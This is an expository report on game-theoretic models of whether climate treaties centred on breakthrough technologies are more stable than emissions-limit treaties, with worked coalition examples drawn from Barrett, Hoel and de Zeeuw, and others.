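# Are international agreements more stable when they centre on a pivotal technology than when they limit current capabilities?

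## Two kinds of agreement and what makes one stable

States that want to contain a shared danger can sign two kinds of treaty. A limits agreement caps what the parties do or have now. A technology agreement commits them to develop, adopt or share a particular technology. For climate change, a limits agreement would cap every country's emissions, while a technology agreement would commit countries to develop a carbon-free energy technology together and then adopt it. For artificial intelligence, a limits agreement might cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model, while a technology agreement might commit rival states to share their methods for making AI systems safe. This report focuses on pivotal technologies, which change states' incentives once they arrive. Climate economists call them "breakthrough technologies". If carbon-free power became cheaper than coal, for example,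 a country would give up coal out of self-interest, and nobody would have to hold it to a promise.

Economists have compared the two kinds of agreement mainly for climate treaties. Both kinds have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worthwhile to join and to keep its word, because no court or government has authority over states. This is hard to achieve when outsiders benefit as much as members do. A country that stays out of an emissions treaty gets the same cooler climate as the countries that paid for it, which economists call free-riding.

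### Three meanings of "stable"

Calling a treaty stable can mean that its members stay in it, that they comply with it, or that its terms stay relevant to the problem over time. A country can stay in a treaty without complying, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the emissions of industrialised countries. Canada ratified the treaty and accepted a cap 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions. By 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above that target (Scott Barrett, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, 2008), and its government later gave up on reaching it. Canada still remained a member until 2011.

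Kyoto did badly on relevance too. Its caps covered only 2008 to 2012, while a coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years, and Barrett thought five-year targets were no way to bring about lasting change. But Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation*, a review of the theory of climate treaties, that a very long commitment risks locking in the wrong numbers, because nobody really knows what the caps should be several decades from now.

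A treaty can also pass all these tests and achieve nothing, because they don't measure its depth, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. When Barrett wrote, only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had not joined the Framework Convention on Climate Change, Kyoto's parent treaty, and compliance with it was perfect. But the convention does not require anyone to reduce emissions. Kyoto did require some countries to, and lost the United States. Canada and Japan then refused to ratify without generous credit for the carbon their forests and soils absorb, so the treaty kept them by becoming shallower. Barrett concluded that fixing one of participation, compliance and depth usually just moves the free-riding to the other two. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* borrows a similar scheme from a survey by Jon Hovi and colleagues, in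 which countries need reasons to ratify with deep commitments, to remain and to comply.

### The participation game

To predict which countries will join an agreement, economists use a game that they adapted in the early 1990s from a model of cartels. A firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price without having to cut its own output, and countries have much the same temptation to stay out of an agreement.

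1. Each country decides for itself whether to join.
2. The members act as one. They choose whatever policy gives the members the largest total payoff, and they ignore the interests of outsiders.
3. Each outsider does what is best for itself alone.

Every country can work out the later steps before it takes the first, so the game is solved by working backwards from the last step. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) states the usual two conditions for a stable coalition: no member gains by leaving (internal stability), and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). In both comparisons, a country takes everyone else's membership as given. A country that leaves expects the others to remain a coalition and to choose again what suits them best.

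In an example based on the linear model in Barrett (1997), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, 20 identical countries each choose whether to act, say by cutting emissions. Each country that acts gives a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself, at a cost to itself of 3.5. Without a treaty, nobody acts, because the cost to a country of acting exceeds its own benefit. If all 20 acted, each would receive a benefit of 20 at a cost of 3.5, for a net gain of 16.5.

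If three of them form a coalition, each member would receive 3 from acting but give up 3.5, so the members do best by doing nothing and the treaty requires no action. With four members, each receives 4 and gives up 3.5, so they act and each gains 0.5 overall. The 16 outsiders also receive 4 each but give up nothing.

None of the four members wants to leave. If one did, the other three would stop acting, and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. No fifth country wants to join, because it gets 4 outside the treaty, whereas as a member it would receive 5 and pay 3.5, leaving 1.5. Larger treaties are unstable because the remaining members would still find it worthwhile to act after one left. A country leaving a treaty of five would go from 1.5 to 4, and one leaving a treaty of all 20 would go from 16.5 to 19. Four is therefore the only stable size at which anyone acts, and at that size the 20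 countries together collect 66 out of a possible 330.

In Barrett's model, the stable number is always the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of acting to the benefit that each act brings. Oddly, this means that raising the cost can raise the stable number if everything else in the example stays the same.

| Cost of acting | Members of the stable coalition | Net gain per member | Gain per outsider | Net gain per country if all 20 acted |
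| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 18.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 10.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 0.5 | none left outside | 0.5 |

Membership is complete only in the last row, where a complete treaty is worth almost nothing. In Barrett's own extreme case, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, and each has a net gain of 1.

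Other models show the same pattern. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from each of two models that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on the outcome without one. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993), likewise found that stable coalitions exist but include only a small number of countries. In the journal version they added that members can enlarge the coalition by paying others to join, but only if countries can commit themselves in some way beforehand. Hoel and de Zeeuw summarise the general finding that stable coalitions are large when there is little to gain from cooperation and typically very small otherwise.

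### Why threats do not rescue the large treaty

States deal with each other year after year, so they can threaten to punish a country that defects. If all 20 countries vowed to stop acting forever once anyone defected, nobody would defect, provided they believed the vow and cared enough about the future. Barrett argues that they shouldn't believe it, because the punishment would also hurt the countries imposing it, and they would renegotiate instead.

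Using the same numbers, suppose one country cheats for a year and then makes amends by acting alone for a year while the others suspend their own efforts. Each punishing country gets 1 that year, from the penitent's effort. If they forgave the cheat at once and all 20 acted, each would get 16.5, so the cheat can expect to be forgiven. In a world of only four countries, full cooperation would give each punisher 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gets from punishing, so the punishment would go ahead. Repetition therefore gives a stable coalition of four again. A threat to suspend cooperation is believable only when cooperation is worth little to the countries making it, which is also why large gains go with small coalitions.

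Barrett concluded from this that a threat that keeps countries from leaving a treaty will also keep them from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do to the others is to behave as if it had left. Once a treaty has dealt with free-riding, it needs no further measures to secure compliance. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably the harder problem, because the others contribute less as soon as a country openly stays out, but if it joins and then cheats, they go on contributing as promised until they notice.

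Most of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about time. Barrett assumes that states barely discount the future, so the gain from one period of undetected cheating is negligible next to all later payoffs. Harstad allows for more discounting. In his simplest repeated game, a member complies with the cuts that would be best for the coalition only if it values a payoff next period at least half as much as the same payoff today. Below that threshold, the members have to settle for smaller cuts. The cuts shrink further if members detect cheating only some of the time, and better monitoring allows deeper ones. In the same game, a larger membership makes it easier to sustain a cut of a given size, because a member that cheats loses the efforts of more partners. A larger membership can therefore make states less willing to join but more willing to comply, so a treaty's designers cannot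 assume that what helps with one will help with the other.

### The "three members" result

Acting was all or nothing in the 20-country example. Much of the literature instead lets each country choose how much to cut, with every further unit costing more than the last. Harstad's review derives the best-known result of that version in a few lines. Let $x_i$ be country $i$'s cut beyond what it would have made anyway, let $b$ measure how steeply the cost of cutting rises, and let $c$ be the harm that one unit of emissions does to each country. Apart from a constant, country $i$'s payoff is

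$$u_i = -\frac{b}{2}x_i^2 + c\sum_{j \neq i} x_j .$$

The first term is the cost to a country of its own extra cut, and the second is its gain from other countries' extra cuts. A coalition of $m$ members counts the harm that each member does to the other $m-1$, so it sets each member's extra cut at $(m-1)c/b$. Outsiders make no extra cut.

Measured in units of $c^2/b$, a member then gets $(m-1)^2/2$. If it leaves, the other $m-1$ members each reduce their cut by one step, to $(m-2)c/b$, and the leaver collects $(m-1)(m-2)$ at no cost. Staying is at least as good only if

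$$\frac{m-1}{2} \geq m-2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad m \leq 3 .$$

In a coalition of three, a member's payoff is 2 whether it stays or leaves, so it is indifferent. With four members, the payoff is 4.5 for staying and 6 for leaving. With ten, it is 40.5 for staying and 72 for leaving. A coalition of two is also stable, and so is having no coalition.

A country's departure does much less damage in the quadratic model than in the linear example, where the loss of one member out of four ended all action. In the quadratic model, each remaining member only reduces its effort. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes this adjustment as a carrot and a stick, because members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. In the quadratic model, the reduction is too small to keep a fourth member from leaving.

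The number of members also does not depend on $b$ or $c$, so neither greater harm from emissions nor cheaper cuts would bring in a fourth member. A technology that only made the cost curve less steep would lead each of the three members to cut emissions more, but the membership would stay at three.

Real treaties have more members than this. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, give an average of 25 countries for international environmental agreements, and more than three quarters of these agreements have more than five members. Part of the gap comes from the choice of cost and damage functions, since other functions can give different coalition sizes. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds trade in goods and fossil fuel to the basic model and finds that the stable coalition may be significantly larger if its members move first.

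Depth probably explains another part of it. Suppose each country gives its own interests a weight of 1 and the other members' interests a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Harstad, following earlier work by Michael Finus and Stefan Maus, shows that the limit on membership then becomes $m \leq 1 + 2/w$. If $w$ is 1, negotiators maximise the members' total payoff and the limit is again three members. A weight of one half allows five, and a weight of one tenth allows 21. Harstad interprets the change from Kyoto, where 37 countries took on binding cuts, to the Paris Agreement of 2015, with 195 signatories and pledges that each country sets for itself, as a move to a shallower agreement with more members.

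In this model, a shallow agreement can produce a larger total cut because more countries join. If the coalition grows to its limit, each member cuts about $2c/b$ whatever the weight, so the 21 members of the shallow agreement together cut about seven times as much as the three committed members did. The best outcome for the 21 together would still require each to cut ten times as much.

A more basic objection is that one country's effort may not tempt the others to relax. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate actions are positively correlated over time. In his model, a government that cuts emissions also shows the others whether a green transition is worthwhile and whether the policies work. The correlation could also have a common cause, such as falling prices for solar panels. Under either explanation, countries'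 expected gains from acting change as the technology develops, whereas the participation game treats them as fixed.

### Other definitions of stability

The small-coalition result depends heavily on what the other members do when one leaves. In the standard game, they carry on as a smaller coalition. Other definitions of stability change that assumption and lead to different results.

The core is a concept from cooperative game theory. In the version that economists apply to climate, the whole coalition dissolves as soon as anyone leaves. A member of the 20-country treaty would then get 16.5 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it would stay. In *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, Tulkens (1997) contrasted this "grand stable coalition" thesis with the "small stable coalitions" thesis of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco.

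Under farsighted stability, a country deciding whether to leave a coalition considers where the departures will stop. In the quadratic model, a coalition of four is unstable and would shrink to three. A country considering leaving a coalition of five therefore expects to end up outside a coalition of three, where it would get 6 instead of the 8 it gets by staying, so the coalition of five is stable. By the same logic, a coalition of eight is also stable, and Harstad reports 13 and 20 as the next stable sizes in calculations by Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra.

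A minimum participation clause makes the threat part of the treaty by providing that no country is bound until a set number have ratified. In the example, if that number is 20, each country is pivotal and all of them join. The threat is again weakened by the possibility of renegotiation, because if one country refused, the other 19 could gain 15.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, and he suspects that such clauses usually help countries to coordinate and do little to deter free-riders.

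Kyoto fits the standard assumption better. When the United States stayed out, the other countries continued with a weaker version of the treaty rather than abandoning it, much as in the quadratic model. Hoel and de Zeeuw use internal and external stability for a similar reason, finding its assumption reasonable for current practice. They add that farsighted threats may fail when countries take time to detect a departure. In *Hope or Despair?*, a review of the formal models, Hovi, Ward and Grundig (2015) still give small coalitions as the standard view but note more recent work in which larger ones can be stable.

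All of these definitions take the cost of acting as given, whereas a technology agreement tries to change it. In the linear example, if research lowered the cost only from 3.5 to 1.5, it would backfire, because the stable coalition would shrink from four members to two and the total gain for the 20 countries would fall from 66 to 37. If research lowered the cost below 1, each country would act on its own without a treaty. If the cost stays above 1, countries can free-ride on adopting the new technology just as they can on other costly acts. Hoel and de Zeeuw report that Barrett's 2006 model of a technology treaty used a fixed adoption cost, so that with a cost above 1 no country would adopt without a coalition. They also report that he found such a treaty in general does no better than a limits agreement.

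## When joint research makes a technology cheap enough to adopt

Barrett's finding comes from a 2006 paper, *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, which models two treaties. One funds research into a technology that would eliminate emissions, and the other commits countries to adopt it. Hoel and de Zeeuw describe the model before changing it, as does Rubio (2015) in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*. In their descriptions, the technology requires a certain amount of research, and any country can use the result whether or not it paid. Countries decide what to contribute before they know which of them will join the adoption treaty. Adopting the technology then costs each country a fixed amount.

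### Why the research gets funded but few countries adopt

In the earlier example with 20 countries, each adoption gives every country a benefit of 1 and costs the adopter 3.5. Four countries will join the adoption treaty and gain 0.5 each, while the 16 outsiders gain 4 each. A country that doesn't yet know which group it will be in can expect to gain 3.3.

Now suppose the research costs 40 in total, or 2 per country. If one country withholds its share, the technology is never developed, so the country saves 2 but loses an expected 3.3. It would also gain nothing by paying more than 2. Each country will therefore pay its share if it expects the other 19 to pay theirs. But if it expects them to pay nothing, it will pay nothing either, because 2 alone would not fund the research.

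Governments may not behave this way. In a policy brief on a proposal that combines research funding with technology standards, Harvard's Belfer Center warned that rich countries may lack the incentive to spend enough on the research.

Even when all 20 countries have paid for the research, the coalition that adopts the technology is again small, with only four members. According to Rubio, the standard result in this literature is Barrett's finding that a treaty can attract more members only if it brings no large gains to countries as a whole.

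The arrangement also rewards the wrong kind of research, because a lower adoption cost can shrink the coalition. The 20 countries would pay up to 66 for a technology that costs 3.5 to adopt but at most 37 for one that costs 1.5. This problem disappears only when the adoption cost falls below 1. At 0.9, the countries would gain a total of 382 without a treaty. Barrett found an exception for technologies that become more attractive as more countries adopt them.

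### Letting research lower the cost of adoption

Hoel and de Zeeuw make two changes. In their model, the adoption cost $c(M)$ falls as research spending $M$ rises, though each further unit of research lowers it by less. Countries also decide whether to join before anyone pays for research, so the same group bears both costs and can balance one against the other. If a coalition of $k$ countries does the research by itself and only its members adopt, each member gets

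$$k - c(M) - \frac{M}{k}.$$

The first term is the benefit from $k$ adoptions, and the other two are the member's adoption cost and its share of the research.

Enough research would lower the cost of adoption to 1, and every country would then adopt out of self-interest. If 20 countries shared the cost of that research equally, each would gain 20 from the adoptions, pay 1 to adopt and pay a twentieth of the research cost. They would be better off only if the research cost less than 380 in total.

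Suppose that $c(M) = 400/M$, so that the bill is 400. Countries will not fund that much research without a treaty, so any coalition would have to fund it alone. Eleven members would each lose about 1 even at the best level of research, so a coalition of that size would do nothing. Twelve members would each gain 0.45, and this coalition is stable because one departure would end the research, while a thirteenth country would get 1.9 inside but already gets 12 outside. Hoel and de Zeeuw conclude that the coalition achieves very little in this case, as in Barrett's model. That is true for the members, but the eight outsiders receive 96 of the total gain of about 101.

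Hoel and de Zeeuw's own numerical example has cheaper research, with $c(M) = 225/M$. Bringing the adoption cost down to 1 now costs 225, or 11.25 per country, and the 20 countries can fund it without a treaty if each expects the others to contribute. Hoel and de Zeeuw call this the "good" non-cooperative equilibrium. There is also a bad one, in which nobody invests.

| Outcome when $c(M) = 225/M$ | Research spending | Adoption cost | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Average over 20 countries |
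| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for all 20 together | 67 | 3.35 | 13.29 | none outside | 13.29 |
| Good outcome without a treaty | 225 | 1 | 7.75 (no coalition) | 7.75 (no coalition) | 7.75 |
| Coalition of 10 | 47 | 4.74 | 0.51 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Coalition of 16 | 60 | 3.75 | 8.5 | 16 | 10 |

Without a treaty, the countries spend more than three times as much on research as would be best for them, because they can get everyone to adopt the technology only by pushing its cost down to 1. A coalition can stop the research much earlier, since its members commit to adopting the technology while it still costs more than it benefits the adopter.

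The smallest coalition that can cover its own costs has ten members. It would form if countries expected no research to happen without a treaty, but it would leave them worse off on average than the good outcome. If countries expect the good outcome without a treaty, a coalition has to offer its members a payoff of more than 7.75. This takes at least 16 members, which is also the size of the largest stable coalition.

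### What holds the sixteen together

A country that left the coalition of 16 would get a payoff of 15 without paying anything if the other 15 countries carried on. But each of those 15 would get only 7.25 by carrying on, against 7.75 if they dissolved the coalition and all 20 countries funded the larger research programme. They would therefore dissolve it, and the country that left would get 7.75 instead of the 8.5 it would have got by staying.

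This resembles the core, which assumes that one departure breaks up the whole coalition. In the 20-country limits treaty, the remaining members would have hurt themselves by dissolving it, but here the remaining 15 gain from dissolving, though only by half a unit each.

The remaining members also have to believe that all 20 countries, including the one that has just walked out, will then coordinate on funding the research. If they think there is about a 7 per cent or greater chance that this will fail and leave everyone with nothing, they would do better to carry on, so a member of the 16 could leave and collect 15. The stable coalition would then have 15 members, falling to 13 at a 50 per cent chance of failure and to 10 if failure were certain.

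The good outcome also depends on a precise spending threshold. If 225 units of spending produce the technology and 224 do not, every contribution is decisive, but research rarely works like that. In *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, Jaakkola and van der Ploeg instead assume that spending affects the chance of a breakthrough. Suppose the chance rose in proportion to spending and reached certainty at 225. A country that withheld its 11.25 would lower the chance by only 5 percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.95. Every country would withhold its share, and the threat to dissolve the coalition would no longer deter it.

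Compliance is a further weakness. Once the 16 have finished their research, adoption costs 3.75 and brings the adopter a benefit of only 1, so each member would rather let the others adopt. If countries could choose again whether to belong, they would face the linear participation game with a cost of 3.75, and the stable coalition would have four members. Hoel and de Zeeuw acknowledge, for the case of expensive research, that the decision to join must remain binding after the investment. The same applies to the 16, because joint research lowers their adoption cost but leaves it above 1.

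### More members, but less for the treaty to do

Changing the 225 in the example shows how the treaty performs when research is harder or easier. A smaller number means less research is needed to bring the adoption cost down to 1. The table assumes that whenever the good outcome exists, countries reach it without a treaty.

| Research needed for an adoption cost of 1 | Average payoff without a treaty | Members of the stable coalition | Average payoff with the treaty | Improvement | Best possible average |
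| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0 | 12 | 5.07 | 5.07 | 11.06 |
| 225 | 7.75 | 16 | 10 | 2.25 | 13.29 |
| 100 | 14 | 19 | 14.64 | 0.64 | 15.53 |
| 16 | 18.2 | 20 | 18.21 | 0.01 | 18.21 |

As research gets easier, the coalition grows and average payoffs rise, but the treaty's benefit shrinks almost to nothing because the countries do nearly as well without it. This is the old pattern of large coalitions with little to gain, in a different and less discouraging form. In the last row, all 20 countries join the treaty and get almost everything that cooperation could offer them, though mainly because of the technology.

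Hoel and de Zeeuw claim that a large stable coalition can substantially improve average welfare, and their example supports this. The coalition of 16 closes about 40 per cent of the gap between the good outcome without a treaty and the best possible one. If the alternative were the bad outcome, in which nobody invests, the same 16 countries would close about three quarters of the gap. But the coalition would not be stable, because its threat to dissolve works only when the alternative is good.

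### When some countries care more than others

In the models so far, every country has the same stake in the problem. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2014), in *Technology Agreements with Heterogeneous Countries*, let the stakes differ and drop the commitment to adopt, so members agree only to pay for research. Every country, member or not, then adopts the technology if it costs no more than the value that country places on the emissions it would avoid. Because no country has promised to adopt, the compliance problem of the 16 does not arise.

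In this version, outsiders contribute nothing to the research. The stable coalition is the smallest group whose benefits cover the cost of the research, assuming that the countries with the most at stake join first. If one member leaves, the rest would lose money by going ahead, so the research stops. This threat to stop is more credible than the one in the earlier model, because the remaining members don't need to count on a better outcome after the coalition breaks up.

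In one of their examples, some of the 20 countries are keen and value each adoption at 2, while the others value it at 1. The adoption cost is $500/M$. Research spending of 250 lowers it to 2, which is enough for the keen countries to adopt. Spending of 500 lowers it to 1, and then everyone adopts. The paper's formulas give these results:

| Keen countries out of 20 | Coalition members | Research spending | Countries that adopt |
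| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 19 | 500 | 20 |
| 10 | 16 | 500 | 20 |
| 11 | 14 | 250 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 | 250 | 12 |
| 20 | 7 | 250 | 20 |

Increasing the number of keen countries from ten to eleven cuts the number of adopters from 20 to 11. With ten, the full programme goes ahead because 16 members can cover its cost, while the cheaper programme would need 17. With eleven, the cheaper programme is worth more to each member because it would bring in more adopters than it would with ten. Fourteen members can then cover its cost, and they have no reason to pay another 250 to bring in the remaining countries.

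More concern about the problem can therefore lead to less action, depending on which countries become more concerned. Full adoption becomes possible in a wider range of cases if the less keen countries come to value adoption more. In the paper's example, that range narrows when the keen countries become even keener, because partial adoption already satisfies them.

The number of members is a poor guide to what these agreements achieve. In this model, when all 20 countries are keen, seven of them pay for research that leads all 20 to adopt, but when only seven are keen, the same result requires 19 members. The coalition stays the same size or shrinks as concern rises, and stays the same size or grows as research becomes more expensive. Hoel and de Zeeuw conclude that a technology agreement can reduce emissions without broad participation.

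The members gain very little from the agreement. With ten keen countries, the 16 members together gain 504 from adoption and spend 500 on research, for a net gain of 4, while the four outsiders gain 19 each without paying anything. A keen member could afford to pay at most 39 towards the research and a less keen member at most 19, so negotiators would have to set the shares almost exactly right. A small error in estimating the cost of the research or each country's gain could stop the agreement from forming.

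Hoel and de Zeeuw say that uncertainty about research would not change their analysis, because expected costs and adoption can replace known ones. That seems reasonable for the coalition's choice of how much to spend, but it does not make the shares easier to negotiate when governments disagree about what to expect.

### An expensive technology held in reserve

A technology can also help while it is still very expensive. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) examines industrial air capture, which uses chemicals to remove carbon dioxide from the air so that it can be stored underground. The paper cites estimates of $100 to $200 per tonne, well above the cost of ordinary emission cuts. But ordinary cuts become steeply more expensive as countries make more of them, while the cost of capturing another tonne stays about the same. Economists call such a technology a backstop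 because its price limits how expensive the problem can become.

Barrett's simulations have 100 identical countries. In one simulation, each tonne that any country cuts or captures gives every country a benefit of 1, and capturing a tonne costs 79.5. A coalition of 79 countries would not capture any carbon, because each tonne would bring its members a total benefit of only 79. A coalition of 80 would gain 80 per tonne, so it would capture as much as it could.

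If a treaty covers only ordinary emissions cuts, three countries join and cut 3 tonnes each, while the others cut 1 tonne each, for a total of 106 tonnes. If the treaty also covers air capture and each country can capture 7,500 tonnes, a coalition of 80 countries becomes stable. Each member then also makes 80 tonnes of ordinary cuts, which brings the world total for ordinary cuts to 6,420 tonnes.

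The 80 members stay because all air capture would stop if one left. A member gets 6,970 by staying and would get 6,261.5 by leaving, since the other 79 would go on making ordinary cuts but would no longer capture carbon. Without air capture, the temptation to free-ride would be too strong for 80 members to keep cooperating on ordinary cuts. With it, they keep cooperating because a member that free-rides on those cuts also loses the benefit of the captured carbon.

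A treaty that combines emissions cuts with air capture works only if each country can capture enough. If each could capture only 10 tonnes, a member of the coalition of 80 would get 3,225 by staying and 6,261.5 by leaving, so the treaty would shrink to three countries that make ordinary cuts and capture nothing. Two separate treaties, one on emissions with three members and one on air capture with 80, would raise total payoffs for the 100 countries from 10,538 to 26,938.

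Economists usually object to such an arrangement because it wastes money. Countries would pay 79.5 to capture a tonne of carbon while passing up ordinary emissions cuts that cost little more than 3 a tonne. Barrett argues that insisting on the cheapest mix can make the air-capture agreement collapse and leave every country worse off.

Two of the five simulations in Barrett's working paper overstate the case for a combined treaty. In the simulation where the treaty seems to help most, air capture costs 19.5 per tonne and 20 countries join. The paper's payoff of 480 for each member omits the 195 that a member spends on capturing its 10 tonnes. With that cost included, a member gets 285 by staying and 441.5 by leaving, so the treaty fails the paper's own test of stability. The second simulation has the same omission, and its treaty also fails, though narrowly, because a member gets 2,605 by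 staying and 2,637.5 by leaving.

The narrow failure disappears if countries build one shared air-capture project. In that case each tonne is worth 5 to every country, so four members are enough to justify capture at 19.5 per tonne. If each of the four can capture only 10 tonnes at home, a member does better by leaving. If they share the cost of a single 1,000-tonne project, each gets 2,725 by staying and only 2,637.5 by leaving. The four stay together because a departure would now stop a much larger project.

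Even a stable combined treaty raises total payoffs only slightly. In the simulation with 80 members and a capacity of 7,500 tonnes, ordinary emissions cuts are about 60 times as large as under an emissions-only treaty. But the countries' total payoff is only 3 per cent higher than with two separate treaties, because air capture provides nearly all the benefit under either arrangement.

### Tests with models of the world economy

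Economists have also simulated technology agreements using data for real regions. Buchner and Carraro, in *Economic and Environmental Effectiveness of a Technology-based Climate Protocol*, found that a self-enforcing agreement is more likely to emerge when countries cooperate on environmental technology than on emissions control. Hoel and de Zeeuw, summarising the study in their 2014 paper, say that technology agreements were usually more stable but did not necessarily do more for the environment. Countries may stay in a research agreement because it requires less of them, so greater stability alone would not be a reason to prefer one.

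In 2008, Nagashima and Dellink instead tested the spread of existing technology between regions, which reduced global emissions but hardly changed the agreement's stability. The quadratic model would predict this, since cheaper cuts lead its three members to do more but don't bring in a fourth. Rubio considers the applied results inconclusive, as several studies find that technology cooperation increases membership while others reach more pessimistic conclusions. The results may differ partly because the technology does different things in each study. When it gradually makes cuts cheaper everywhere, one country's departure changes little, whereas the large coalitions in the theoretical models depend on a departure stopping the research or the project altogether.

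## When each adopter makes adoption more attractive to the next

Barrett's exception in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* covers technologies with increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each adopter makes them cheaper or more useful for the next. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) gives two examples: hydrogen cars become more practical as the fuel network grows, and plants that capture their carbon dioxide can share pipelines to the storage sites. *Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale, 2018) lists increasing returns as one of three features that distinguish the climate problem from an ordinary tragedy of the commons.

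### How a lower cost changes the game

A made-up example, much simpler than Barrett's model, shows what increasing returns can do. As before, there are 20 countries, and each adoption gives every country a benefit of 1. Adopting costs a country 5, less 0.2 for every other country that adopts. If $k$ others adopt, a country that also adopts gets

$$(k+1) - (5 - 0.2k),$$

while a country that stays out gets $k$. Adopting is therefore better by $0.2k - 4$, which is negative even when all 19 others adopt. If all 20 adopted, each would pay 1.2 and have a net gain of 18.8, but each could get 19 by staying out while the others went ahead. This is a prisoners' dilemma: every country does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

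Suppose that research lowers the starting cost from 5 to 4. Adopting is then better by $0.2k - 3$. A country breaks even if 15 others adopt, which is the tipping point, and gains if 16 or more do. If all 20 adopt, each pays 0.2 and has a net gain of 19.8. A country that dropped out would get 19, so no country has a reason to leave.

The outcome in which no country adopts is also stable, because the first to adopt would lose 3. Economists call this a coordination game. Each country wants to do what enough others are doing, and the difficulty is getting them all to the better outcome.

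In the coalitions of the previous section, members stayed because leaving would stop the research or break up the coalition. Past the tipping point, no such threat is needed, because a country that abandons the technology gives up something worth more to it than it costs. The same incentive therefore secures both participation and compliance.

### Barrett's switching treaty

In *Getting to Zero*, a set of slides from 2022, Barrett compares two games. In the first, countries cut the emissions of the technology they already use. This game is a prisoners' dilemma, and even a very high carbon tax leaves some emissions. In the second, countries choose whether to switch to a zero-emission technology that becomes cheaper as more of them switch. The new technology may be very expensive at first. Barrett cites an estimate of about €1,370 per tonne of carbon dioxide for Norway's promotion of electric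 cars. The second game is either another prisoners' dilemma or a coordination game, depending on the costs.

For the coordination game he proposes a treaty with three stages:

1. Each country decides whether to join.
2. The members decide together whether to switch.
3. Each outsider decides for itself whether to switch.

Outsiders will switch if enough members have switched to reach the tipping point. Members can foresee this, so they switch if there are enough of them to reach it. Barrett concludes that all countries join and switch.

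He assumes that a group too small to reach the tipping point does nothing. That isn't quite right in the made-up example with a starting cost of 4, because four members would each gain 0.6 by switching together, even if nobody followed. A fifth country would get 1.8 inside the treaty but 4 outside, so it would stay out. Any outsider that switched alone would lose 2.2. The treaty could therefore get stuck at four members, much like the treaties in the participation game.

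A minimum participation clause can prevent this. Suppose no member has to switch until 16 countries have joined. Joining then carries no risk, because the treaty requires nothing until the sixteenth country joins, and at that point everyone's payoff rises from 0 to 19.8. Any country still outside will then want to switch anyway. Unlike the same clause in the limits treaty, this one doesn't require a threat to abandon the whole effort if one country refuses.

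Conditional promises have a poor record when the game remains a prisoners' dilemma. Kyoto's limits became binding only after enough countries ratified, and Barrett thinks this condition did little to change behaviour. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same, but they refused and the Community dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, Europe offered a 15 per cent cut on similar terms. The others refused again; a European cut would not have made their own cuts any cheaper.

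Barrett would apply the switching treaty to one industry at a time. Ships could run on ammonia and aircraft on synthetic fuel, while steelmakers could replace coal with hydrogen. In *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties* (2008), he argued that a treaty covering every sector is only as enforceable as its weakest part. Splitting it up may make the total cuts more expensive, but he accepts this in exchange for better enforcement. In a 2024 article he still recommended sector agreements, with access to trade linked to each country's obligations.

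Barrett acknowledges that even a complete switch in one sector may do little for the climate. Hydrogen cars, for example, reduce emissions only if the hydrogen comes from a clean source. Countries could therefore pass the tipping point for adopting the cars and keep using them while the plants that make the fuel continued to emit.

### Research bought for its strategic effect

Research that lowers the starting cost can be worth far more than the money it saves adopters. The table uses the made-up example again.

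| Starting cost | Other adopters needed before adopting pays | Loss to a country that adopts alone | Payoff per country if all 20 adopt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | more than the 19 there are | 4 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 21.8 |

In the last two rows the payoff exceeds 20 because the technology saves its users money once everyone has it.

If all 20 countries were going to adopt anyway, research that lowered the cost from 5 to 4 would save them 20 in total. But at a cost of 5 nobody adopts without a treaty, so the research is worth up to 396 to them if it leads all 20 to adopt. Compared with a small treaty, which would have five members and a total payoff of 79, the research would still be worth 317. Lowering the cost only to 4.9 would not change countries' decisions, because they would still do better by staying out.

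Barrett distinguishes the same possibilities. Some research has no strategic value, some lowers the tipping point in an existing coordination game, and some turns a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. He is most interested in research that no country would fund alone but that all would gain by funding together.

Not every country has to help fund the research. If it cost 50 in the example, no country would fund it alone for a gain of 19.8, but three could split the cost, and each would still gain about 3 after paying its share. The other 17 would free-ride on the research but still adopt the technology, which is what the three need from them.

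This calculation assumes, as Barrett does, that countries are certain to coordinate on adoption once the research is done. If the chance were only one half, each country could expect 9.9 from the research, and six countries would have to join to cover its cost. Governments will therefore be harder to recruit for the research if they doubt that the adoption treaty will succeed.

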